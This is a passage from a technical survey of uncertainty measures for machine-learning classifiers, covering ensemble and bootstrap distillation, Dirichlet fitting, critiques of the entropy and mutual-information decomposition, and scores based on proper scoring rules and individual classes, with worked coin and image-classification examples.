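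Shen and colleagues compared three distillation methods with six classical evidential ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested how well each method detected unusual images by epistemic uncertainty and misclassified images by total uncertainty. Ensemble distribution distillation and bootstrap distillation did better than the classical methods, especially on CIFAR-100, and bootstrap distillation was close to the best on both tasks. Shen and colleagues also report that bootstrap distillation corrects the faults they had found in the classical methods' epistemic scores. This correction matters more for deferral than the detection results do, because those results depend only on how the scores rank images. They leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

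The designer has to train every bootstrap model before the final network. This gives up part of the computational saving that motivated evidential learning, although prediction still takes little compute.

Fitting a Dirichlet to several models' predictions can also distort how much they disagree. Suppose one of two models gives cat 95% and the other gives it 5%, with dog as the only alternative. Their mutual information is 0.71 bits. The best-fitting Dirichlet has both concentrations at about 0.43 and a mutual information of 0.48 bits. A network that adds 1 to its evidence cannot have a concentration below 1, so its mutual information here is at most 0.28 bits, the value for a flat Dirichlet. An agent that used the compressed network would therefore understate the strongest disagreements, which are the cases where it is most likely to need a mentor.

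### Fitting and calibrating ensembles

Two papers from 2026 keep the ensemble and work on its outputs. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained 100 ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the probability of the correct class for one photograph of a car varied widely among them. They fit a Dirichlet to such predictions separately for each input by matching the means and variances. If the models' probabilities for a class have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the Dirichlet formulas give a total concentration of

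$$S=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1.$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $S$ is 24. If the standard deviation doubles, $S$ falls to 5.25. This method doesn't use an evidential loss, so there is no $\lambda$ to choose, but the whole ensemble has to run on every new input.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used the variance of the fitted Dirichlet to decide which predictions to withhold. At matched levels of risk, the remaining predictions were at least as accurate as those of evidential classifiers. They also show that an evidential classifier can collapse when there are many classes and little data. When the penalty was not increased gradually, evidence grew without limit for all classes and accuracy fell to chance.

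An ensemble's disagreement may also have the wrong size. Heiss and colleagues note that some researchers recommend training each member on a different resample of the data and others on the full set, which produces less disagreement. Their method adjusts the two uncertainties separately after training. Let $f_m(x)$ be the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ their average. The calibrated prediction is

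$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ makes every member more or less confident, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. $c_2$ moves the members away from their average or towards it. Suppose two members assign cat probabilities of 73% and 95%. Setting $c_2=2$ changes these to 50% and 98%, which lowers their average from 84% to 74%. If both members had predicted 88%, $c_2$ would change nothing. The designer picks the pair of constants with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out data.

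In the best cases on text classification, the method reduced this loss by 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and an ensemble of five beat conventionally calibrated ensembles of up to 50. Each held-out input has only one label, so the labels can test only the averaged prediction. They can still determine $c_2$ because the formula assumes that one constant relates disagreement to error at every input. The fit makes the disagreement useful for prediction but does not show that it has the right size.

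### Errors that all the models share

If every member of an ensemble gives the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement for $c_2$ to enlarge, and a distilled network will copy the consensus. *Position* (2025) turns this into a general objection to methods that measure epistemic uncertainty by how much models vary. For squared error, the expected gap between a trained model's prediction $\hat\theta$ and the true probability $\theta$ has two parts:

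$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)+\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2.$$

Retraining reveals the variance but not the second term, the squared bias, which is the same for all the retrained models. The paper argues that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance is, and that the regularisation commonly used in neural networks can cause bias even when the network is flexible enough to represent the truth.

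Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a regularised learner adds 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails to its data before computing the frequency. Over many samples of 100 tosses, its estimates average 70%, which is 20 points below the truth, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Without the imaginary tosses the standard deviation would be 3 points, so regularisation biased the estimates and also made the learner look more certain. With 10,000 tosses the average estimate is 89.6%. More data removes the error, so it is epistemic by the usual definition, but comparing retrained models would not detect it.

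The paper's second criticism is that existing methods do not fully capture even the variance, because each reflects different sources of it. Among the distillation methods, for example, ensembles capture variance from random starting weights and bootstrap models capture variance from the choice of training examples, so their scores measure different quantities.

The CIFAR-10H results suggest that even large, lightly regularised networks can have substantial bias, although defenders of ensembles can argue that they should have little. The ensemble's reported variance was about a quarter of its squared error on the original images. On the harder images, the error almost tripled and the variance did not change, so the ratio fell to about a tenth.

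Paired labels can reveal errors that all the models in an ensemble share, because they measure the gap between prediction and truth whatever its cause. But they do so only for the kinds of input on which the designer has collected pairs, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave the detection of unusual inputs as an open question. A designer could apply the correction that Johnson and colleagues derive from held-out pairs to any variance estimate, including an ensemble's. Because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor, an input on which the models share an error would still rank below one on which they disagree.

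## Objections to the entropy and mutual information decomposition

Even an agent with a good second-order distribution, whether from repeated labels or from many retrained models, must reduce it to a number before comparing it with a threshold. The usual formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into expected entropy, called aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, called epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues argue that these names are misleading even when the second-order distribution is exactly right.

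### Six axioms and a coin

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have. In plain words, they are:

- A0: None of the measures is ever negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain of the outcome probabilities.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the flat belief.
- A3: Spreading a belief out without changing its average never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In a strict version, it always raises them.
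- A4: Moving a belief towards even odds without changing its shape never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
- A5: Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

The table applies the entropy formulas to five beliefs about a coin's chance of heads. Where a belief includes two possible values for that chance, each has a probability of one half.

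| Belief about the chance of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any value equally likely | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either 40% or 60% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Either 0% or 20% | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 |

Mutual information breaks A2. It is 0.279 bits for the flat belief but 1 bit for someone who knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues say this person clearly knows something, so the ranking is the wrong way round. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates rather than ignorance. Mutual information is the average divergence of the candidates from their mean, and the flat belief includes many candidates close to 50%, which lower that average.

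The last two rows break A5. Both beliefs have two candidates 20 points apart, but mutual information is almost four times as high for the pair near zero. An agent with a threshold of 0.05 bits would ask its mentor about one coin and not the other. The reason is that entropy changes fastest near certainty. For a narrow belief with average $\bar\theta$, the mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{2\ln 2\;\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}\ \text{bits},$$

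so the same variance counts for more as $\bar\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the effect with two flat beliefs, one between 30% and 70% and the other between 45% and 85%, for which they give 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so they are right about the direction, but the effect in their example is much smaller than they report.

Total uncertainty fails the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the average prediction. It is 1 bit for each of the first four beliefs in the table, which range from perfect knowledge that the coin is fair to no knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues grant that one could call the next toss equally uncertain in all four cases, but they find it counter-intuitive that total uncertainty ignores how much the learner knows.

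### A false proposition and a contradiction

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information violates A3, but this is a mistake. Spreading a belief around the same average leaves total uncertainty unchanged. Because entropy is strictly concave, scattering each candidate around its old value lowers the expected entropy, so mutual information rises by the same amount and satisfies even the strict version of A3. Their example moves from a belief split between 45% and 95% to the flat belief. This changes the average from 70% to 50%, so A3 does not apply. Mutual information also rises in this example, from 0.242 to 0.279 bits.

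The axioms also conflict with one another. Start from the flat belief and replace each candidate coin, whose chance of heads is $\theta$, with a two-headed coin with probability $\theta$ and a two-tailed coin otherwise. The average chance of heads does not change, but the new belief is that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed. Under strict A3 this belief must have more epistemic uncertainty than the flat one, while under A2 it cannot have more, so no measure can satisfy both.

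The weak version of A3 avoids the contradiction if the measure gives the two beliefs the same value. One could, for example, cap the variance of the belief at $1/12$, its value for the flat belief. But such a measure treats the flat belief and all more spread-out beliefs as representing equal ignorance, which is hard to justify except as a way to satisfy A2.

### How ignorance affects the noise estimate

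The objection to the aleatoric term does not depend on A2. The true noise of an unknown coin could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but expected entropy for the flat belief is 0.721 bits. Wimmer and colleagues stress that this number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. It would be a meaningful average if a machine minted coins with every bias equally often and the learner had picked one of them. But a learner who knows nothing about the coin reports the same flat belief and gets the same 0.721, even though there is no such machine to justify the average.

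The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is wrong for a two-headed coin, for example. The coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but a learner who starts from a uniform prior does not know that.

| Heads seen in a row | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 9 | 0.439 | 0.384 | 0.055 |
| 19 | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.029 |

More tosses eventually remove the whole bit of uncertainty, yet the formula initially counts 0.721 bits of it as aleatoric. After nine heads, it counts almost nine tenths of the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric. An agent that asked for help only with epistemic uncertainty would therefore treat most of what it could still learn as irreducible noise. The error shrinks as tosses accumulate, so it matters most when the agent has seen little data and most needs to know whether to ask.

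Wimmer and colleagues extend this into an argument against adding the two parts together. They argue that before any data arrive, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale and the parts must sum to the total, then aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero, although the coin may well be fair. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise. As data accumulate, this difference should approach the true noise from below, while total uncertainty approaches it from above. Other ways to avoid this problem are to let the two parts sum to more than the total or to measure them on different scales.

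This argument relies on A2, because the premise that epistemic uncertainty starts at its maximum is A2 applied to a learner with a flat prior. The entropy formula avoids the contradiction because it violates that premise. Anyone who rejects A2 can therefore keep the sum, but must accept that its aleatoric term is an estimate that depends on what the learner knows.

### Measurements on image classifiers

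To see whether trained networks show the same problem, Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, using between 1% and 100% of the training images. They averaged each uncertainty over the test images and scaled it so that 1 is the maximum.

| Share of training images | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
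| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The noise in the test images was the same throughout, but the aleatoric estimate fell by a factor of about 15. The epistemic estimate fell by a factor of only about three, and it rose between 1% and 2%. More data therefore reduced the supposedly irreducible part more than the epistemic part. This is expected from the two-headed coin example, since most photographs in CIFAR-10 have a clear label and little true noise.

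The learning method affected the uncertainty estimates as much as the formula did. Wimmer and colleagues also used a Laplace approximation, which trains one network, places a Gaussian distribution around its weights and samples ten networks from it. With 1% of the MNIST digits, total uncertainty was 0.78 under this method, nearly all of it epistemic. For the ensemble it was 0.05, two thirds of it aleatoric. When they gave random polygons to classifiers trained on rectangles, the Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic score, while the ensemble raised both. In tests on tabular data, giving each member of a random forest more capacity considerably lowered the aleatoric estimate but changed accuracy little. An agent's designer could change how much uncertainty counts as noise by picking a different architecture.

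Another test by Wimmer and colleagues is weaker evidence. Shrinking the MNIST digits to 3 by 3 pixels raised the ensemble's aleatoric score to 0.53 and left its epistemic score at 0.01. They had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise too, because the boundaries between classes become more complicated. But the networks still had all the training images, and each image had far fewer details to learn. Removing features can turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, just as adding them can do the reverse, so the low epistemic score may be correct.

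These experiments cannot show how much of the problem comes from the formula, because ten networks only roughly approximate an exact Bayesian belief. The coin calculations show that some of the problem would remain under exact inference.

### Whether the axioms are binding

Defenders of mutual information can answer that it has an exact meaning that does not depend on any axiom: it is the amount of information that one more observation is expected to give about the unknown probabilities. If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, a single toss shows which it is and gives 1 bit. If every bias is equally likely, one toss gives only 0.279 bits on average. The higher value for the first belief is therefore correct as a measure of how much one would learn from one toss. The same reasoning covers the A5 example. If the chance of heads is either 0% or 20%, one head identifies the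 coin, but if it is either 40% or 60%, one head only moves the odds from 50–50 to 60–40.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) dispute A2 in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. They imagine a machine with a button that lights either a red or a green signal. If the user knows that the same signal will light every time but not which one, the two candidate predictions differ as much as possible. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty about a prediction should then be at its highest, because it should depend on how much the candidates' predictions differ, not on how many candidates remain. They say that uncertainty about the parameter is highest under a flat belief, but that the user is trying to predict the signal.

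Another difficulty with the claim that a flat belief represents the greatest ignorance is that flatness depends on how one describes the coin. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* points out that a uniform distribution does not stay uniform under a nonlinear change of variable. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might adopt a flat belief about the chance of two heads in a row, $\theta^2$. This implies the belief Beta(2,1) about $\theta$, with an average of 67% heads and a mutual information of 0.197 bits, compared with 0.279 bits for a flat belief about $\theta$. Neither flat belief represents total ignorance better than the other. The problem is worse for neural networks, because a flat belief over the possible networks implies a belief about the label probabilities that differs between inputs and is usually uneven.

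The proponents of the axioms partly accept this. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), including Wimmer and Hüllermeier, restate the list in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* and call A2 "not without controversy". They also add an axiom that aleatoric uncertainty must be zero when every candidate is certain of some outcome, as for the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. Expected entropy satisfies it. Wimmer and colleagues end their own paper by asking whether a probability distribution can represent ignorance at all, since a flat one could mean either knowing nothing or knowing that all the possibilities are equally common. That doubt concerns the second-order distribution itself, so no formula applied to it could remove the doubt.

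A5 is also a choice. Variance satisfies it and equals 0.01 for both of the last two beliefs in the coin table. Sale and colleagues build measures on variance partly because it satisfies A5. Someone who scores predictions by squared error has grounds to treat the two beliefs alike, but logarithmic loss penalizes a mistake near certainty more heavily. Whether A5 should hold therefore depends on which mistakes matter to the user, and it is hard to see why every user should accept it.

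### Comparing candidates with one another

Schweighofer and colleagues agree with Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information has a fault, but they locate it elsewhere. Mutual information compares each candidate with the averaged prediction, as though the average were the truth. For the machine with the button, the average is 50% red, and the user already knows that this is false. They propose comparing the candidates with one another instead. Their epistemic measure draws two candidates $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ independently from the belief $Q$ and averages the divergence between them:

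$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\tilde\theta\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\tilde\theta)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\bar\theta)\big]}_{\text{mutual information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\theta\,\|\,\theta)\big]}_{\text{reverse mutual information}}.$$

This change leaves the aleatoric term the same, so that term still depends on ignorance. The epistemic term increases, which increases the total.

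| Belief about the chance of heads | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Either 40% or 60% | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Either 20% or 80% | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| Any value equally likely | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| Either 0% or 20% | 0.108 | infinite |
| Either 0% or 100% | 1 | infinite |

The pairwise divergence distinguishes the flat belief from the belief that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, while mutual information is practically the same for both. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the infinite value for the last belief as expected, because someone who bet on red would be infinitely surprised by green.

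Under logarithmic loss, mutual information is the expected extra loss of a forecaster who announces the average of the candidates instead of the true probabilities. The pairwise divergence is the expected extra loss of one who announces a single candidate picked at random. A forecaster who picks "two heads" for a two-tailed coin gives the actual outcome a probability of zero and suffers an infinite loss. An agent that can average its candidates has no reason to forecast this way. The divergence is infinite however unlikely one of the candidates is. If the agent is 99.9% sure that a coin has two heads and gives the remaining 0.1% to two tails, the pairwise divergence is still infinite, whereas the mutual information is 0.011 bits. An agent that compared the pairwise score with any finite threshold would always ask in such cases. Networks with a softmax output never give exactly zero, so in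 practice the score would be finite but could be very large.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the measure separates ordinary photographs from unusual ones on ImageNet, using four ways of producing the candidate models. The AUROC rose in all four cases. With dropout, for example, it rose from 68.2% to 72.0%, but with an ensemble of different pretrained networks it rose only from 71.7% to 71.8%. For natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, it rose by up to 12 points in three cases and fell from 89.0% to 88.0% with that ensemble.

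Their follow-up, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable to the new measure. It derives nine measures by varying which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the truth. Mutual information and the pairwise divergence are two of the resulting epistemic terms. When the measures were used to choose which MNIST digits to label next, the pairwise divergence was among the worst and mutual information was the best of the epistemic ones. The entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, did equally well. On a harder dataset of clothing images, all the epistemic measures did worse than that entropy.

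They also measured accuracy on the images left after rejecting the most uncertain ones, at rejection rates from 0% to 50%. Averaged over these rates and four image datasets, accuracy was 90.2% with total entropy, 90.1% with mutual information and 89.8% with pairwise divergence, against a baseline of 83.0%. So on ordinary images, an agent that hands uncertain cases to a mentor would gain far more from using any of these scores than from choosing the best one. That finding does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, or to agents that need a score with a meaningful scale.

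### Mutual information as an estimate

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the dispute arises because researchers use the two words for too many different things. "Aleatoric" can refer to the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the model's current expected entropy. For a coin, the first three are equal. They differ when the model is wrong. For example, a linear model of a curved relation stays uncertain because it cannot fit the curve, however little randomness the data contain. Expected entropy differs from all three until the model has seen enough data.

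They apply the same distinction to mutual information, which many users read as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. With finite data, it is only an estimate of that amount. In the coin example, total uncertainty starts at 1 bit under the flat belief, and unlimited tosses bring it to the coin's true entropy. The actual reduction is 0 for a fair coin, 0.531 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 1 bit for a two-headed coin. Mutual information under the flat belief is 0.279 bits in every case. That is the correct average if coins of every bias are equally common, but it can be far from the actual reduction for a particular coin.

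More data can even increase total uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row with probability one in eight. A learner who sees this after starting from a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads has a total uncertainty of 0.722 bits, of which 0.121 bits are epistemic. Further tosses will eventually raise the total to 1 bit, so the learner had underestimated its uncertainty and could not have detected this from either component.

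Mutual information is a much better estimate of what a single observation reveals about the parameters. Starting from a flat belief, either result of the first toss gives 0.279 bits of information, so here the estimate is exact whatever the coin's true bias. In simulations with exact inference, Bickford Smith and colleagues also found a smaller error in estimating the one-step gain than the long-run reduction, and both errors shrank as data accumulated. They suggest that this is why mutual information often works for choosing which examples to label, where only the next few labels matter, but they do not claim that the result is general. The poor performance of epistemic measures on the clothing pictures supports their caution.

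Their alternative starts from a decision and its loss function. It defines the uncertainty of a belief as the expected loss of the best action under that belief. This gives the variance when the action is to predict a number under squared error, and the entropy when the action is to predict a distribution under logarithmic loss. On this account, the user's loss function determines the right measure, so it doesn't have to be chosen by axiom.

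The reducible part is then the expected fall in this uncertainty as new data arrive. It depends on the loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the process that supplies the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the fall after a realistic amount of data, since no one can measure it after an unlimited amount. Even this estimate usually relies on the model to simulate unseen data. After three heads in a row, the learner would simulate mostly heads and so underestimate how much it still has to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty computed from a model alone cannot show whether to trust the model, and that users have to check it against outside evidence.

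This definition of reducible uncertainty includes the source of the data, and a mentor can count as a source. Suppose an agent predicts the sale price of a house from its floor area. More records of price and floor area would not remove the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the location. A mentor who knows the location makes that uncertainty reducible, but does not change the agent's mutual information.

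## Other measures of epistemic uncertainty

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the user's loss function should determine the measure of uncertainty. On this view, each loss gives its own split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives these measures for classification and tests which loss suits which task.

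### One split for each loss

Let $\ell(\hat\theta,y)$ be the loss for predicting $\hat\theta$ when the label turns out to be $y$. Total uncertainty is the loss that the learner expects when it announces its averaged prediction $\bar\theta$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect if someone told it the true probabilities $\theta$ first, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

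$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}[\ell(\bar\theta,y)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}[\ell(\theta,y)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}[\ell(\bar\theta,y)-\ell(\theta,y)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The logarithmic loss recovers the entropy formula, and the Brier score gives a variance. The zero-one loss, which is 1 if the class with the highest probability is wrong and 0 otherwise, gives a measure that Hofman and colleagues believe is new to machine learning.

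| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $H(\bar\theta)$ | $\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$ | mutual information |
| Brier | $1-\sum_k\bar\theta_k^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[1-\sum_k\theta_k^2]$ | $\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(\theta_k)$ |
| Zero-one | $1-\max_k\bar\theta_k$ | $\mathbb{E}[1-\max_k\theta_k]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\max_k\theta_k]-\max_k\bar\theta_k$ |

Suppose two equally credible models classify photographs as cats or dogs. Their probabilities of cat are 90% and 60% for the first photograph, and 65% and 35% for the second.

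| Loss | Photograph | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (bits) | 90% and 60% | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 |
| Logarithmic (bits) | 65% and 35% | 1 | 0.934 | 0.066 |
| Brier | 90% and 60% | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.045 |
| Brier | 65% and 35% | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| Zero-one | 90% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Zero-one | 65% and 35% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Mutual information assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the first photograph, the Brier score assigns the same amount to both, and the zero-one loss assigns more to the second. Under the zero-one loss, the first photograph has no epistemic uncertainty because both models predict cat, so learning which model is right would not change the prediction.

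The zero-one score therefore violates the strict form of A1, in which only someone certain of the probabilities has zero epistemic uncertainty. It also violates A5, because shifting both candidates by the same amount raised the score from 0 to 0.15. The Brier version satisfies both. No score in the table satisfies A2, and the coin with either two heads or two tails is again the counterexample. All three scores use predictions the designer already has, so switching between them takes almost no extra work.

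*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* presents an earlier version of the idea, in which the learner predicts with a candidate drawn at random from its belief instead of with the average. Under the logarithmic loss, the epistemic measure is then the pairwise divergence of Schweighofer and colleagues. Under the Brier loss, it exactly doubles, from 0.045 to 0.09 in the example. The 2025 paper returns to the averaged prediction.

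### Which loss suits which task

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer on some inputs, and users judge it by its average loss on the rest at every rejection rate. Hofman and colleagues prove that the best policy is to keep the inputs with the lowest expected loss. If three inputs have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, keeping them in that order gives average losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.27 for one, two and three inputs kept. The reverse order gives 0.50, 0.35 and 0.27. The model's estimate of the expected loss is its total uncertainty under the loss the user cares about, so it should reject the inputs with the highest total uncertainty first.

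This result undermines the common practice of comparing epistemic scores by rejecting inputs and plotting accuracy on the rest. Hofman and colleagues call this practice questionable because it judges the scores on a task that calls for total uncertainty. However, the proof assumes that the learner's estimate of its expected loss ranks the inputs correctly, and an overconfident network may get that ranking wrong.

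With two classes, all three total scores rank inputs identically, but the choice of loss can change the ranking when more than two classes are plausible. For example, one input might have average probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 54%, 23% and 23%. The second has higher entropy (1.46 bits against 1), but the top class is more likely to be wrong for the first (50% against 46%).

The experiments fit this analysis. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict types of forest cover from tabular data. For each of the three losses, rejecting predictions by the total uncertainty measure that matched the loss worked best, with the clearest gain for the zero-one loss. On CIFAR-10 the rejection curves nearly coincided, because the two most likely classes together had 98.9% of the probability on average.

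Mutual information was the best of the three epistemic scores at detecting unusual inputs. The table gives each score's AUROC in percent for an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unusual inputs | Logarithmic | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Photographs of places | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| House numbers | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

The order was the same with dropout and with a Laplace approximation. The Brier version did much worse for a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With dropout, it separated house numbers from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 58.0%, compared with 96.9% for mutual information. This is probably because a network spreads its prediction for an unfamiliar image over many classes, so each class has a small probability, and the variance of a small probability cannot be large.

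The third task was active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks examples to be labelled. Hofman and colleagues used digits, clothing and several sets of medical images, and ran 50 rounds of labelling on each. Picking by the zero-one epistemic score gave the lowest error throughout. They explain that a label is most useful where the candidates disagree about the top class, and that the other scores can be high even when all candidates agree on it. They compared only epistemic scores, so the experiment does not show whether total entropy would have done better, as it did on clothing images in the tests by Schweighofer and colleagues.

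### Scores for individual classes

A doctor may care much more about the doubt over one diagnosis than about the doubt over the rest. Sale and colleagues therefore treat each class as a yes-or-no question and split its uncertainty separately. Under squared error, the split for class $k$ is

$$\underbrace{\bar\theta_k(1-\bar\theta_k)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

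If one model assigns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to cat, dog and fox, and another assigns 30%, 60% and 10%, the epistemic scores for the three classes are 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The score for fox is 0 because both models give it the same probability. Summing over the classes gives exactly the Brier measures.

Sale and colleagues prove that these measures satisfy A2 only for total uncertainty. In the same theorem, they claim that the measures also satisfy the strict version of A3, but only the epistemic part does, because total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction.

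In one example, an ensemble classified a scan of a patient with a malignant tumour. Both uncertainties were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma, which suggests asking an expert to label more cases of those two cancers. The summed scores performed about as well as the entropy formula. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the unusual inputs, the AUROC was 76.1% for the variance and 76.0% for mutual information.

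Variance has the weakness that appeared on ImageNet. For a class with an average probability of 1%, it can never exceed 0.0099, however much the candidates disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing by the average:

$$C_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_k)}{2\,\bar\theta_k}.$$

Suppose two models give a rare disease probabilities of 0% and 2%, and a common disease 49% and 51%. The variance is 0.0001 for both diseases, but $C_k$ is 0.005 for the rare one and 0.0001 for the common one. The formula for $C_k$ comes from the leading term of a series for mutual information in nats, so the sum of $C_k$ over all classes approximates mutual information. Like mutual information, this sum satisfies A0, A1 and A3 but violates A2 and A5. Toure and Stephens count satisfying A3 as an advantage over mutual information, but they rely on a mistaken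 claim by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information violates A3.

The approximation is good only when the candidates are close together. For the coin with a 0% or 20% chance of heads, the scores sum to 0.080 bits, while the mutual information is 0.108 bits. Toure and Stephens provide a warning signal based on how lopsided the candidates are around their average. In this example the candidates are symmetric, so the signal is zero even though the sum is about a quarter too low.

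Toure and Stephens tested the scores on about 40,000 photographs of the retina, sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of them serious enough to need treatment. The classifier referred its most uncertain cases, and they measured harm as the share of the remaining serious cases that it called safe. When it referred 20% of the photographs, this share was 30.2% using the larger $C_k$ of the two serious grades, 33.9% using mutual information, and 40.9% using the variances of the serious grades. Part of the gain over mutual information comes from restricting the score to the serious grades. With dropout in place of variational inference, the advantage over mutual information nearly vanished, and another score they had designed as a fallback did best.

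Their label-noise test checks whether an epistemic score stays constant when only the noise changes. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and divided the relative change in the epistemic score by the relative change in the aleatoric score. A ratio of 0 means that the added noise did not change the epistemic score.

| Training | Mutual information | Sum of $C_k$ |
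|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, whole network Bayesian | 0.005 to 0.023 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, whole network Bayesian | 0.009 to 0.040 | 0.004 to 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed pretrained network with a Bayesian last stage | 0.74 to 1.83 | 0.76 to 1.97 |

The difference between the rows is far larger than the difference between the formulas. Toure and Stephens conclude that the quality of the distribution over weights matters at least as much as the choice of measure. A ratio near zero seems to be the right target for mutual information but not for every score. For example, after about 100 tosses, exact inference gives a mutual information of 0.007 bits both for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 90% of the time. But the variance of the belief about the probability of heads is 0.0025 for the fair coin and 0.0009 for the biased coin, because noisier outcomes make the probability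 harder to estimate.

Computing $C_k$ takes little extra work, but the sum grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the sum was 1.17 times the mutual information with one way of approximating the distribution over weights and 1.89 times with dropout.

### Distances between beliefs

Another approach measures each kind of uncertainty as the distance from a belief to the nearest belief that has none of it. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines epistemic uncertainty as the distance to the nearest point mass, which is a belief that puts all its weight on one set of outcome probabilities. Total uncertainty is the distance to the nearest belief that assigns probability 1 to one outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest belief in which every candidate set of probabilities assigns probability 1 to some outcome.

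The paper uses the Wasserstein distance. The distance from a belief to a single point is the average distance of the candidates from that point, because all of the belief has to move there. For two classes, the distance between two candidates is the difference in their probabilities of cat.

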